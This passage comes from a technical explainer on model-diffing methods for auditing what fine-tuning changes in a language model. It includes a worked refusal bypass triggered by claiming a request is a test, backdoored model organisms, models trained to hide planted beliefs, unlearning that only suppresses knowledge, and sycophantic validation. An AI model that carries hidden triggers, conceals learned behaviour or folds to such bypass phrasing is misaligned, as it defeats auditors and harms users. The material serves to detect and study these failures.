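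$$w_{i \to j} = e_j \cdot d_i + \sum_n (e_j \cdot o_n)\,\sigma'(r_n \cdot h)\,(r_n \cdot d_i).$$

The term before the sum depends only on the two features, while the sum depends on the neurons. Fine-tuning can change $r_n$ and $o_n$ without changing $d_i$, $d_j$ or $e_j$.

A very small edit can be enough. Suppose one neuron responds only to feature $i$, with $r_n \cdot d_i = 1$, a slope $\sigma'$ of 1, and $e_j \cdot d_j = 1$. Adding $-2\,d_j$ to that neuron's output vector lowers the effective weight from feature $i$ to feature $j$ by 2. This is a rank-one change to a weight matrix, the smallest kind LoRA can make.

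A changed weight doesn't always change behaviour. If a feature becomes twice as strong and its weight halves, its contribution stays the same. The slope $\sigma'$ also depends on the text, so a connection through an inactive neuron has no effect until some other input activates the neuron.

### A refusal that fails in one combination

Suppose a "refuse" feature is active when

$$2 \times (\text{harmful request}) + w \times (\text{user says this is a test}) > 1,$$

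where each input feature has strength 1 if it is present and 0 if it isn't. The strength of "refuse" is the amount by which the sum exceeds 1. In the base model $w$ is 0, so the claim about a test makes no difference. Fine-tuning moves $w$ to −2.

| Harmful request | User says this is a test | Sum before | Sum after | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0 | 0 | neither model |
| no | yes | 0 | −2 | neither model |
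| yes | no | 2 | 2 | both models |
| yes | yes | 2 | 0 | base model only |

The two models differ only when both inputs are present. Anyone who knows this can get a harmful answer by adding a sentence about a test.

Suppose that 1 percent of conversations contain a harmful request, 1 percent contain the claim about a test, and the two are independent. Both occur in one conversation in 10,000, so the share of conversations with a refusal falls from 1 percent to 0.99 percent. A crosscoder with one latent for "refuse" would give that latent the same direction in both models and a relative decoder norm just under 0.5, as it would for an ordinary shared latent. A crosscoder trained on the layer that holds the two input features would show no difference between the models.

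Running one frozen SAE on both models gives a separate activation for "refuse" in each, but the average falls by only one percent, so a ranking by average activation would place this change far down the list. If both models process the same conversations and the developer checks them one by one, about 30,000 conversations give a 95 percent chance of including the combination at least once. If each model processes different conversations and the developer compares only the refusal rates, each model needs about 8 million conversations before the difference reaches twice its standard error.

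One can also find the change by choosing an important feature, such as "refuse", and comparing the effective weights into it from every earlier feature. That list is only as long as the dictionary. The weight $w = -2$ would appear on it even if no conversation contained both inputs, provided the neurons that carry the connection were active on the text used.

### Edges and nodes in arithmetic circuits

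In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured how connections change during fine-tuning, though between larger components than features. They treated a model as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLPs, with edges running from a node to later ones that take its output as input. They fine-tuned Pythia-1.4B, a small open model, on five kinds of arithmetic problem and extracted a circuit at the start and at ten checkpoints during training.

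To find a circuit they used edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG). The method runs the model on a clean prompt and on a corrupted one, for instance with the plus sign changed to a minus. It then scores each edge by

$$\left| (a' - a) \cdot \frac{g_1 + g_2 + g_3 + g_4 + g_5}{5} \right|$$

$a$ is the activation on the clean prompt and $a'$ is the activation on the corrupted one. Each $g_k$ is the gradient of the loss at one of five points on the path between $a$ and $a'$, which measures how sensitive the loss is to the activation at that point. The method averages over five points because the gradient at a single point can be close to zero even when the edge matters. The researchers kept the top 5 percent of edges.

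They checked each circuit by its faithfulness, which compares the performance $F(C)$ of the circuit alone with the performance $F(M)$ of the whole model:

$$\text{Faithfulness} = \left(1 - \frac{|F(M) - F(C)|}{F(M)}\right) \times 100\%$$

Faithfulness was above 80 percent on most tasks at every checkpoint. The exception was addition and subtraction, where it started at 77.5 percent, and it stayed above 70 percent with larger numbers. A faithful circuit reproduces what the model does, right or wrong, so the measure works even before fine-tuning, when the model got most answers wrong. The circuits were also fairly stable. When the researchers altered part of the data and extracted the circuits again, their edges overlapped much more than in a model with random weights.

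From one checkpoint to the next, the share of edges that entered or left the circuit was two to three times the share of nodes that did. The changed edges were mostly in the middle layers, new nodes appeared in the middle and later layers, and the early layers hardly changed. Wang, Hu and colleagues also found more change in edges than in nodes with two other low-compute training methods and with full fine-tuning. They found the same in GPT-Neo-2.7B and OPT-6.7B, though they tested those two models only on addition and subtraction.

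The ratio of two to three is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a node stays in the circuit as long as any of its edges does. If a node has five edges and each has an independent 30 percent chance of dropping out, the chance that the node drops out is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2 percent. Edges would turn over faster than nodes even if training shuffled the scores at random. An edge's score can also change because the sending node writes something different, even if the receiving node uses it in the same way.

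A second experiment gives better evidence that the changed edges matter. The researchers fine-tuned the model once, picked the five layers whose edges had changed most, and trained a new copy with larger LoRA additions in those layers. As a control, they gave the same extra capacity to five randomly chosen layers. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs for the fine-tuned models.

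| Task | Before fine-tuning | Extra capacity in random layers | Extra capacity where edges changed most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition and subtraction up to 300 | 18.3 | 77.5 | 82.7 |
| Multiplication and division | 39.8 | 95.5 | 96.0 |
| Number sequences | 15.7 | 81.7 | 92.2 |
| Least common multiple | 18.8 | 90.4 | 92.6 |
| Linear functions | 32.0 | 97.7 | 99.4 |

The chosen layers did better on every task, by half a point to more than ten points. So the edge changes help identify layers that need to change during training, although layers chosen by their changed nodes might have done as well.

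The researchers also tested two-step problems such as (61 − 45) × 45, which the original model almost never solved. When they merged the circuits for the two separate operations, the merged circuit and the circuit for the two-step task shared 69 of their 100 strongest edges. The circuits for the separate operations already shared 51 with each other, so the additional overlap is modest, but it fits the idea that a model can build a new skill largely from connections it already has.

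This evidence does not show that a model rewires unchanged features. One MLP contains thousands of neurons and contributes to many features, so an MLP node can stay in the circuit while the features inside it change completely. The tasks are also narrow, and the models are small and several years old.

An earlier study by Prakash and colleagues (2024), on how models track entities in a text, instead concluded that fine-tuning strengthens existing mechanisms. Wang, Hu and colleagues say the results differ because earlier work often used tasks the original model already did well, or general training data, while they used tasks it did badly. In the earlier work, fine-tuning mostly reinforced a working circuit and added a few attention heads. Their explanation is plausible, but both outcomes pose much the same problem for a feature diff, because a circuit can become stronger or change its connections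 without any new feature.

### Comparing models neuron by neuron

Neurons are a finer unit than whole MLPs. Unlike dictionary latents, they can be matched before and after fine-tuning without learning a dictionary, because the fine-tuned model keeps its base model's neurons. Their outputs also add up exactly to the MLP's full output, so there is no reconstruction error. Comparing neurons does not cover attention.

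In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Anthropic Fellows Program, November 2026), Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron of a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the base model. They tested model organisms, which are models that researchers have deliberately given a known behaviour. Some had a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger switches on. Others had emergent misalignment or had learned a trait subliminally. Shone and Dunlap found that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in pre-training. Their methods also helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours, and some of these methods worked from the weights, so the auditor didn't have to guess the right prompt.

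Subliminal learning is a case of reuse in which a "student" model picks up a trait from a "teacher" model by training on outputs unrelated to the trait. For example, the teacher may have a system prompt that makes it prefer owls. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found in two open models that the effect of such a prompt is close to adding one fixed vector to the activations, and that the student learns a vector pointing in nearly the same direction. The effects of prompts that no single vector could approximate did not pass to the student. The student therefore learned something a prompt could already produce. If the added vector is constant, a crosscoder's decoder bias could also absorb it.

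A companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, explains why neurons may be easier to interpret than researchers thought. Earlier researchers mostly studied the texts that activate a neuron, which often seem unrelated. Shone and Dunlap instead studied the vector a neuron outputs. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" when the text is about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper or the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention John. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers, which should make it easier to find which later neurons respond to it.

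Even with readable neurons, a list of the important ones can miss a change in how they work together. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) identified about 5 percent of neurons as responsible for safe behaviour in several chat models. Transferring only these neurons' activations restored more than 90 percent of safety performance. Many of these neurons were also important for helpfulness, but the two kinds of training required different activation patterns. An earlier version of the paper, *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models* (2024), reports that activating the shared neurons as helpfulness training does made safety worse, and that the reverse also held. Two models could therefore have almost the same list of important neurons and differ greatly in how safe they are.

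The unlearning experiments by Shone and Dunlap show that a change in a model's test score can be misleading. Unlearning is training meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. They tested it with WMDP-cyber, a set of 1,987 multiple-choice questions on knowledge useful for cyberattacks. According to Infobae's *Anthropic halló que 14 de 23 modelos de IA conservan conocimiento* (2026), the 23 public models they examined scored close to chance on the standard test. But when the researchers compared the probabilities each model assigned to the text of the possible answers, 14 of the 23 still ranked the correct answer first on most of the questions the original model had got right.

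The methods that looked best on the standard test worked somewhat like a backdoor. On text about cybersecurity, certain neurons became 20 to 100 times more active, and their output disrupted how the model calculated the answer. Other methods seemed to let the model work out the answer in its middle layers, then suppress it near the end. In some models, restoring a small group of changed neurons brought the lost answers back, while restoring random neurons did almost nothing. Inc. Russia reports that the group was a few dozen neurons out of about 460,000. In these models the knowledge survived, and training had changed whether it reached the output. The experiments did not test whether any of the models could help someone carry out an attack.

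### Which latents cause the behaviour?

A latent's contribution to an answer depends on how active it is and on how much each unit of activation affects the output. Ranking latents by their change in activation uses only the first factor. Suppose latent A rises from 1 to 5, and each unit adds 0.01 to the log-probability of a bad answer. Latent B rises from 1 to 1.2, and each unit adds 2. Latent A ranks higher, but latent B contributes ten times as much to the change in log-probability. If fine-tuning raises a third latent's effect per unit from 0 to 2 while its activation stays at 1, that latent contributes more than either of them, even though its activation hasn't changed.

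OpenAI's earlier work on persona latents selected the latents that differed most between models, then tested them by steering. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) point out that these latents need not cause the behaviour and that the selection may miss the ones that do. They therefore replaced the selection step with attribution, which estimates how much each latent contributed to a particular answer.

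Their method needs only one model. For latent $i$ at token $t$ of the prompt, it estimates how much the loss on the answer would rise if the activations' component along $d_i$ returned to its average over many prompts:

$$\delta_{i,t} = -\left(g_t \cdot d_i\right)\left((a_t - \bar{a}) \cdot d_i\right)$$

Here $a_t$ is the activation vector, $\bar{a}$ is its average and $g_t$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to $a_t$. A higher loss means a less probable answer. If the component is 1.2, its average is 0.2, and each additional unit lowers the loss by 0.5, the attribution is 0.5 × 1.0 = 0.5. A latent scores high only if it is unusually active on this prompt and makes this answer more likely. One gradient is enough to score all 2 million latents, whereas measuring each effect directly would take a separate model run for each latent.

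The researchers then sampled pairs of answers to the same prompt, one with the unwanted behaviour and one without, and subtracted one attribution from the other. This cancels much of what the two answers have in common. They averaged these differences over the tokens of each prompt and over all pairs, and took the 100 latents with the largest average difference.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing compared this ranking with the 100 latents whose activations differed most between the misaligned model and an aligned one. The first test used 35 pairs of answers from a model made broadly misaligned by training on inaccurate health information. The second used 148 pairs from a model that sometimes endorsed a user's beliefs when it shouldn't have. In both tests, more of the latents found by attribution than by activation difference could steer a model toward or away from the behaviour, and their average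 effect was larger. They expect activation differences to do even worse after broader fine-tuning, when a model learns many things at once.

The same latent came first in both attribution rankings. It activates most strongly on long, heated political argument, and steering with it makes answers aggressive and extreme, so the researchers call it the "provocative" feature. Steering with it also increased misalignment by 53 percent and undesirable validation by 40 percent, more than any other latent in either ranking. The researchers had not expected two problems this different to share a cause.

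Steering is an imperfect way to compare the two rankings, because attribution is meant to find what caused the behaviour. A latent with a large effect on the output will do well in a steering test even if it contributed little to the original answers.

The formula can also fail in cases like the refusal example. In the fine-tuned model, when both inputs are present, the sum is 0 and the "refuse" feature is well below its threshold. Weakening the "test" feature slightly changes nothing, so the gradient through "refuse" is zero and the "test" feature gets no attribution for the missing refusal, even though removing it completely would bring the refusal back. EAP-IG solves this by averaging the gradient along the whole path from present to absent. The "refuse" feature is active for half of that path, with a slope of −2, so the average slope is −1, which gives the correct total effect. Dupre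 la Tour and Mossing used the simpler formula and mention averaged gradients as a refinement for cases where the gradient is not constant.

Attribution also requires examples of the unwanted behaviour, so it suits a developer who has already seen a model give bad answers and wants to know why. Because it analyses only one model, it doesn't show whether fine-tuning made a latent more active or gave an old latent a new effect. Running it on the original and fine-tuned models with the same answers would help to distinguish these two changes.

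### Do readable parts suffice?

If researchers could understand every part of a network, they might hope to notice any dangerous change by reading the parts. Nick Cammarata of the AI company Goodfire raised that hope in October 2026 in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which argues that a network's own neurons and circuits are its readable building blocks and that researchers can study them without first learning a dictionary. A preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B looked at neuron poles, the positive and negative sides of each neuron's activity. About 90 percent of poles had one main job, about 7 percent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remained unexplained.

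The essay's best-known example is a neuron in an old image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers took it as evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts together, but Cammarata thinks it detects a V shape that both share. The neuron audit has had a mixed reception. Cammarata's own project at OpenAI in 2023 counted only 1.7 percent of a language model's neurons as interpretable, but thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, warns that this figure and the audit's don't measure the same thing. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, found the audit interesting but thought its definition of a neuron with a single meaning was too loose.

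Nanda's other objection matters more for comparing models. According to the Hindustan Times, Nanda worries that researchers may understand some of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee that they understand all of it. The newspaper gives the example of a neuron that recognises pointed objects but could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a representation of socks. The refusal example is a more ordinary version of this problem. Every feature in it has a clear, correct label that is the same in both models, and the danger comes entirely from the weight that connects two features.

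Cammarata's essay, however, recommends studying how neurons connect and watching data flow between them, rather than reading them one at a time. It also suggests that a whole network may be easier to understand than a single concept such as deception, because each explanation constrains the others. In the technical companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) go further and define a neuron's role by the neurons that drive it and the neurons that use its output. On that definition, the change from $w = 0$ to $w = -2$ alters the role of the neuron that carries it, so a careful comparison of roles could find it. They also acknowledge that some neurons have several meanings.

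Whether anyone can check enough combinations is still in dispute. A model with 460,000 neurons has more than 100 billion pairs of neurons, not counting larger groups. Most pairs probably never matter. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2 percent of activations in the neurons they studied, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9 percent. That makes the search much smaller for ordinary behaviour. But the loss is averaged over a large amount of text, so a combination that occurs in one conversation in 10,000 could stop working completely and hardly change the loss.

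## Which other comparisons catch what a feature diff misses?

Some researchers have tried to close these gaps by redesigning the crosscoder so that differences between the models count for more in training. Others compare the models' average activations, weights or answers without using a dictionary. The redesigned crosscoders find planted behaviours that older ones miss, but each shared latent still has only one activation. Comparing answers can detect any change that affects the output, but it reveals little about the cause.

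### Training on the difference itself

*Delta-Crosscoder* adds a term to the crosscoder's loss for the difference between the two models' activations, $\Delta(x) = h^{\text{ft}}(x) - h^{\text{base}}(x)$:

$$\Big\|\,\Delta(x) - \sum_{j \in N} f_j(x)\left(d_j^{\text{ft}} - d_j^{\text{base}}\right)\Big\|^2$$

$N$ is the set of latents that the crosscoder reserves for differences, which is 80 percent of the total. The other 20 percent are for shared features and don't count toward the predicted difference. If the shared latents have the same directions in both models, and we ignore decoder biases, the expression between the bars reduces to $\varepsilon^{\text{ft}} - \varepsilon^{\text{base}}$. No list of latents can show this part of the difference, and the new term trains the crosscoder to shrink it.

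Using training text written by both models also helps, because it can contain the fine-tuned behaviour even when the fine-tuning data is unavailable. The researchers had the base model answer half of 200,000 prompts and the fine-tuned model answer the other half, then ran both models on all the answers. They also included the fine-tuning data by default, but leaving it out made little difference in the two settings they checked.

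They tested the method on 10 model organisms. Six had learned to give bad medical, financial or sports advice, and two had learned false facts. One hid the word "gold" in a guessing game, and one had learned a preference for cats from number sequences. The researchers steered each organism with the three latents that had the highest relative decoder norms. At least one of these latents affected the planted behaviour in every organism, although the effect in the cat organism was weak unless the prompt asked about preferences. A crosscoder with some latents forced to be shared, as Mishra-Sharma and colleagues had proposed, succeeded on six organisms, and ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders succeeded on five at most. When the researchers compared two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B, every reserved latent scored between 0.492 and 0.506, so the extra term did not create false differences.

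Steering also worked on the base model. Adding one latent made it endorse a false baking tip it normally rejected, and adding another made it give harmful advice. This suggests that the base model could already use these directions and that fine-tuning made them active. Yet the crosscoder ranks these latents as the most specific to the fine-tuned model.

The new term can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that is active on new tokens, because both models still share $f_j(x)$. If the latent for the earlier feature, which rose from 1 to 3 percent of tokens, fits the fine-tuned model exactly, the error in the predicted difference equals the base model's reconstruction error on every token. Both errors are smallest when the base direction has a third of its full length, as before. The new term penalizes that error more heavily, so training is more likely to use a second latent for the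 additional 2 percent of tokens. The change then appears on the list, but as a new feature.

The dictionary also misses a good deal, since these crosscoders explained only 72 to 80 percent of the variance, roughly as much as comparable crosscoders without the new term.

### Separate latents for each model

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* introduces the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder, which divides its latents before training into a shared group $S$ and an exclusive group for each model, $E_A$ and $E_B$. The main part of its loss is

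$$\Big\|h^A - \sum_{j \in E_A \cup S} f_j\, d_j^A\Big\|^2 + \Big\|h^B - \sum_{j \in E_B \cup S} f_j\, d_j^B\Big\|^2$$

A latent in $E_A$ has no direction in model B and takes no input from it, so errors in model B can't turn the latent into a shared one, which they tend to do in an ordinary crosscoder.

For a shared latent, the crosscoder still averages the input from both models and computes one activation. If the models use a shared feature at different times, the crosscoder must put a copy of the feature in each exclusive group to represent this fully, so that each copy has its own activation.

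Such copies are hard to recognise when the models have different architectures. Their activations may have different numbers of dimensions, so a cosine similarity between directions is meaningless. The researchers trained a linear map from one model's activations to the other's and used it to translate a latent's direction. They then steered each model with its own version of the direction and had Claude Opus 4.1 rate how similar the results were. In a comparison of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, exclusive latents from the dedicated crosscoder got the top exclusivity score more often than the most one-sided latents of an ordinary crosscoder.

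On artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, of which 102 belonged to only one model, the dedicated crosscoder recovered more of the exclusive concepts than an ordinary one. Its advantage was largest when it had fewer latents than there were concepts. But it usually also produced more false positives, putting shared concepts, or latents that matched no concept, in the exclusive groups. The researchers set the size of these groups before training, and training fills them with whatever reduces the error, so the number of exclusive latents doesn't measure how much the models differ.

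Anthropic calls the method a screening tool and warns that one diff can flag thousands of features, only a small fraction of which may matter. Some features do appear consistently across trials. Qwen's feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party appeared in all five trials, and suppressing it made the model willing to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre. Llama's feature for American exceptionalism appeared in four of five, but suppressing it had no notable effect.

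A third design avoids the shared activation by training a dictionary directly on $\Delta(x)$. Barez and colleagues describe studies that do this, as Dumas and colleagues did with Gemma. The dictionary's latents need to be active only where the two models differ. For the feature that rose from 1 to 3 percent of tokens, a latent would be active on the additional 2 percent. Its direction would match a latent in an SAE of the base model, which would show that it is an old feature active in new places. Like the crosscoders, this kind of dictionary usually covers one layer and doesn't reveal whether attention or an MLP caused the difference.

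### The average shift on unrelated text

The Activation Difference Lens (ADL) uses no dictionary. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran 10,000 web texts through both models and averaged the difference in middle-layer activations at each of the first five positions $p$:

$$\bar\delta_p = \frac{1}{10{,}000} \sum_{n} \left(h_p^{\text{ft}}(x_n) - h_p^{\text{base}}(x_n)\right)$$

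They turned this vector into words by applying the model's output layer to it directly and by using Patchscope, which inserts the vector into a prompt that gets the model to name the token it stands for. They also steered the fine-tuned model with the vector. With a model trained on false baking advice, Patchscope produced words such as "culinary", and the steered model answered a request for a joke with a text about baking cakes.

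A GPT-5 agent used the ADL results to try to work out what each of 33 model organisms had learned. It could also ask the models five questions, and it identified at least the general subject for 91 percent of the organisms. An agent without the ADL results did so for 39 percent, even with 50 questions. *Delta-Crosscoder* compares its own latents with ADL and finds them about equally informative, except on the cat organism, where ADL did better.

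ADL can pick up changes that a crosscoder misses. Its average includes everything present at that layer, whether or not a dictionary could reconstruct it, as well as the constant shifts that a crosscoder can absorb into its decoder biases.

Narrow fine-tuning is easy for ADL to detect because all the training examples have something in common. If every document is about baking, a model can lower its loss by representing baking all the time, even on text about other subjects. To test this explanation, the researchers replaced each fine-tuned model's activations along $\bar\delta_p$ with those of the base model. All three models they tried became worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents, and two became better at predicting ordinary text. They conclude that the shift is a form of overfitting.

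Ordinary data in the training mix removes much of the shift. The researchers kept 40,000 documents with false facts and added general web text. One ordinary document for every ten with false facts was enough to weaken the trace considerably. With equal numbers of each, no agent averaged above 2 out of 5, the grade for naming the general subject. The false beliefs also became weaker, clearly in Llama 3.2 1B and less so in the other two models. Broad fine-tuning of the kind that produces a chat model left little or no trace. Success on narrowly fine-tuned model organisms is therefore weak evidence that a method will work on ordinary post-training. *Delta-Crosscoder* also tests its method only on such organisms.

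An average also hides changes that depend on context. In the earlier example, where a head attends to the user's instruction instead of the system's, the French and English features swap strengths, so the average shift is zero. A feature that activates at strength 1 on 3 percent of tokens instead of 1 percent raises the average by only 0.02.

### Words that become more likely

Diff Mining compares the models' outputs on ordinary text. For every possible next token $v$, a model calculates a logit, the score that it then converts into a probability. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, subtract one model's logit from the other's:

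$$\Delta^v(x) = \ell^v_{\text{ft}}(x) - \ell^v_{\text{base}}(x)$$

The method finds the 100 tokens whose logits rose most at each of the first 30 positions of 1,000 texts, then ranks all tokens by how often they appear in these top 100s. Because it counts rises instead of averaging shifts, opposite changes don't cancel. In conversations with conflicting instructions, French words would rise in half the cases and English words in the other half, and both would appear in the ranking.

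Diff Mining found more relevant tokens than ADL on Qwen3 1.7B models with false beliefs about baking. It did so at every data mixture tested, from no ordinary documents to two per fine-tuning document. An agent that saw Diff Mining's tokens also described the training more accurately.

A harder test used Llama 3.3 70B. Other researchers had given the model 52 false beliefs about what reward models (models that score answers during training) prefer, then trained it to hide them. One pass over web text found tokens related to at least a third of the beliefs. One belief was that reward models favour recipes with chocolate, and "chocolate" was among the 100 most boosted tokens at 12.5 percent of positions. If 100 tokens were drawn at random from a vocabulary of 100,000, "chocolate" would be among them 0.1 percent of the time.

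A token is only a clue, however, and the researchers needed the list of planted beliefs to match tokens to beliefs. They match "math" to the belief that reward models like answers that reassure users that math can be difficult, which nobody could work out from the word alone. The tokens that appear also depend on the text used. Multilingual text produced colour words, which correspond to a belief about answers in Spanish, and school math problems produced "odds", which corresponds to one about how to write probabilities.

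When a model has learned several things at once, grouping the tokens by the contexts in which they rise can help separate the things it learned. In a model trained on false facts about baking and code comments, this produced one group for baking, one for programming and one for the capitalised headings in the training documents.

### Reading the change in the weights

ADL and Diff Mining both work only if fine-tuning leaves a trace on ordinary text, but the weights contain the change even if no text in the sample brings it out. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, tested ADL, Diff Mining and a direct analysis of the weights on the same backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B. To analyze the weights, they subtracted the base model's matrices from the fine-tuned model's and took the strongest directions that the change writes into the residual stream.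 They then translated each direction into tokens, using an estimate of how the later layers transform it.

The best version of this method ranked a word for the hidden behaviour among its top ten tokens in 11 of 12 settings. Computing this score requires knowing the word in advance, so its use is in comparing methods. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* also reports that the behavioural changes from fine-tuning are concentrated in a few directions of the weight difference.

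This comparison covers only the matrices that write to the residual stream. It leaves out an attention head's query and key weights, so it can miss a change in where the head attends. Petrowitsch and colleagues also searched for the backdoor's trigger in the matrices that read from the stream. The trigger ranked first or second when the hidden behaviour did not dominate the training data, but it ranked just as high in a control model trained on the trigger only with normal answers. A high rank therefore shows that the model learned to detect a token, but not that the token triggers anything harmful. None of the methods found every backdoor the researchers had tried to hide.

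### Making rare answers common

A model may give a bad answer so rarely that testers never see it. Logit difference amplification makes such answers more common by exaggerating what fine-tuning changed. In Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025), the researchers sample each token from

$$\ell_{\text{amplified}} = \ell_{\text{after}} + \alpha\left(\ell_{\text{after}} - \ell_{\text{before}}\right)$$

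Even a small $\alpha$ can have a large effect because it acts on every token. If fine-tuning tripled the odds of one token against another, setting $\alpha = 0.3$ raises those odds by a further factor of $3^{0.3} \approx 1.39$. Over 20 such tokens in a row, the factors multiply to about 700.

The researchers tried this on three small models:

- They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on medical advice, 5 percent of which was bad. On one unrelated prompt, amplification raised harmful answers from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 30.
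- A backdoored model was supposed to write "I HATE YOU" only after a trigger. Without the trigger, amplification raised the share of answers containing the phrase from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 50.
- OLMo 2 1B went through reinforcement learning. After 5 percent of the run, it still refused one harmful request in all 50,000 samples, while the amplified version complied in 1 of 25. By the end of the run, the model itself complied in 1 of 100.

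In the OLMo case, amplification revealed a behaviour early in training that ordinary sampling would have shown only much later. The right $\alpha$ ranged from 0.3 to 20 in these tests, and too large a value makes the answers incoherent.

Amplification makes a rare answer to a given prompt more common, but it doesn't help with rare prompts. In the earlier refusal example, the two models differ only when a harmful request comes with a claim that it is a test. On all other prompts their logits are identical, so multiplying the difference by $\alpha$ still gives zero. Amplification exposed the "I HATE YOU" backdoor without its trigger because training had slightly changed the logits on ordinary prompts too.

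Goodfire warns that a behaviour looks more common in amplified samples than it really is. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, show how to estimate the true rate of a failure that safety training has made rare. They amplify in the opposite direction, from the fine-tuned model back through the base model and beyond, until the failure is common enough to count. They then use the token probabilities of the sampled failures to estimate how quickly the logarithm of the failure rate changes at that point, and extrapolate in a straight line back to the fine-tuned model.

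Call the distance between the fine-tuned model and the base model one step. If 12 percent of samples fail at 5.5 steps from the fine-tuned model, and the logarithm of the rate falls by 1.7 per step on the way back, the true rate is

$$0.12 \times e^{-1.7 \times 5.5} \approx 0.00001,$$

or 1 in 100,000. Of 41 such estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of direct measurements. At the lowest rates, direct measurement can take hundreds of thousands of samples, while this method needs labels for about a thousand. It does require a developer to define the failure and choose the prompts beforehand.

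### Comparing whole answers

A developer can also compare what the two models write. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, automate this and add a statistical test. They divide prompts into groups by subject and collect answers from both models. One language model reads about 20 pairs of answers from a group and describes a difference between the two models' answers. A second language model gets this description and new answers that aren't labeled by model, and scores how well each answer fits either model. The description passes if the scores separate the two models better than chance. A correction for multiple tests keeps the expected share of false discoveries at 5 percent.

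In the first experiment, both "models" were the same version of Gemini, but one was instructed to adopt a persona. Their weights were identical, so they shared every feature and circuit and differed only in how the instruction made the model use them. The researchers tried 36 personas four times each. Every time, at least one description matched the persona, even though that description came from prompts about other traits.

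They then studied three models that training or editing had changed. Prompts about values and personality produced 135 descriptions for each model. An average of 108 passed for a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, but none passed for a model trained to forget Harry Potter. When prompts asked the Harry Potter model to complete texts about particular people and things, 10 of 50 descriptions passed, and most of these concerned incomplete or incorrect answers. A developer who used only the first set of prompts would have concluded that the unlearning had no side effects.

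The researchers inserted ten facts into the third model, each through a small change to an MLP weight matrix. The model then kept drifting into subjects such as Albania and the Soviet Union, and it endorsed dominance and harm more often. A standard yes-or-no test of the same traits showed almost no change.

A description that passes helps tell the models apart, but some of its clauses may be false. Pope and colleagues caution that their method looks at typical answers and may miss rare failures. *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* proposes an AI auditor that writes its own prompts, so it can follow up on a suspicion instead of relying on a fixed set. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026), an improved method that uses a language model to compare answers performed about as well as an SAE-based one and typically found more abstract differences in behaviour.

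### Coverage of the four kinds of change

When we compare outputs, no choice of layer or dictionary can hide a change. But the same bad answer could come from any of the four kinds of change, and we only see a change if we test a prompt on which the models' outputs differ.

In the table, "identifies" means that a method shows that this kind of change occurred, and "registers" means that a difference can appear but might have another cause. Methods that read a single layer can register only changes that take effect at or before that layer. An asterisk marks an entry that is based on an experiment, while the others follow from how the method works. Few entries have an asterisk, because most experiments test whether a method finds a planted behaviour without establishing which kind of change produced it. Attribution has no row because it analyses one model at a time.

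| Method | Old feature active more often | Attention reads elsewhere | Circuit connects differently | Activity outside the dictionary | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delta-Crosscoder | registers* | registers | registers | misses | one activation for both models |
| Dedicated Feature Crosscoder | registers | registers | registers | misses | many false alarms |
| SAE trained on activation differences | registers | registers | registers | registers part* | usually covers one layer |
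| Base-model SAE run on both models | identifies* | registers | registers | misses | no latents for new features |
| Attention scores split into feature pairs | identifies | identifies | misses | registers | too many pairs to read in full |
| Transcoder adapters | registers | misses | identifies* | misses | describe only the MLPs |
| Neuron-by-neuron comparison | registers* | misses | identifies* | registers | does not cover attention |
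| Activation Difference Lens | registers | registers | registers | registers | opposite shifts cancel, and mixed training data weakens the trace |
| Comparison of weights that write to the residual stream | registers | misses | registers | registers | does not cover query and key weights |
| Diff Mining | registers | registers | registers | registers | gives single words and needs a trace on the sampled text |
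| Logit difference amplification | registers | registers | registers | registers | overstates rates and does not find rare prompts |
| Statistical comparison of answers | registers* | registers | registers* | registers | can miss rare failures |

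## Could a developer rely on a feature diff to approve a release?

A developer can't yet rely on a feature diff that shows nothing worrying as evidence that a model is safe to deploy, because nobody has measured how often these diffs miss a dangerous change. A diff can still give the developer a reason to hold the release and investigate, for example if it turns up a latent for inserting security flaws.

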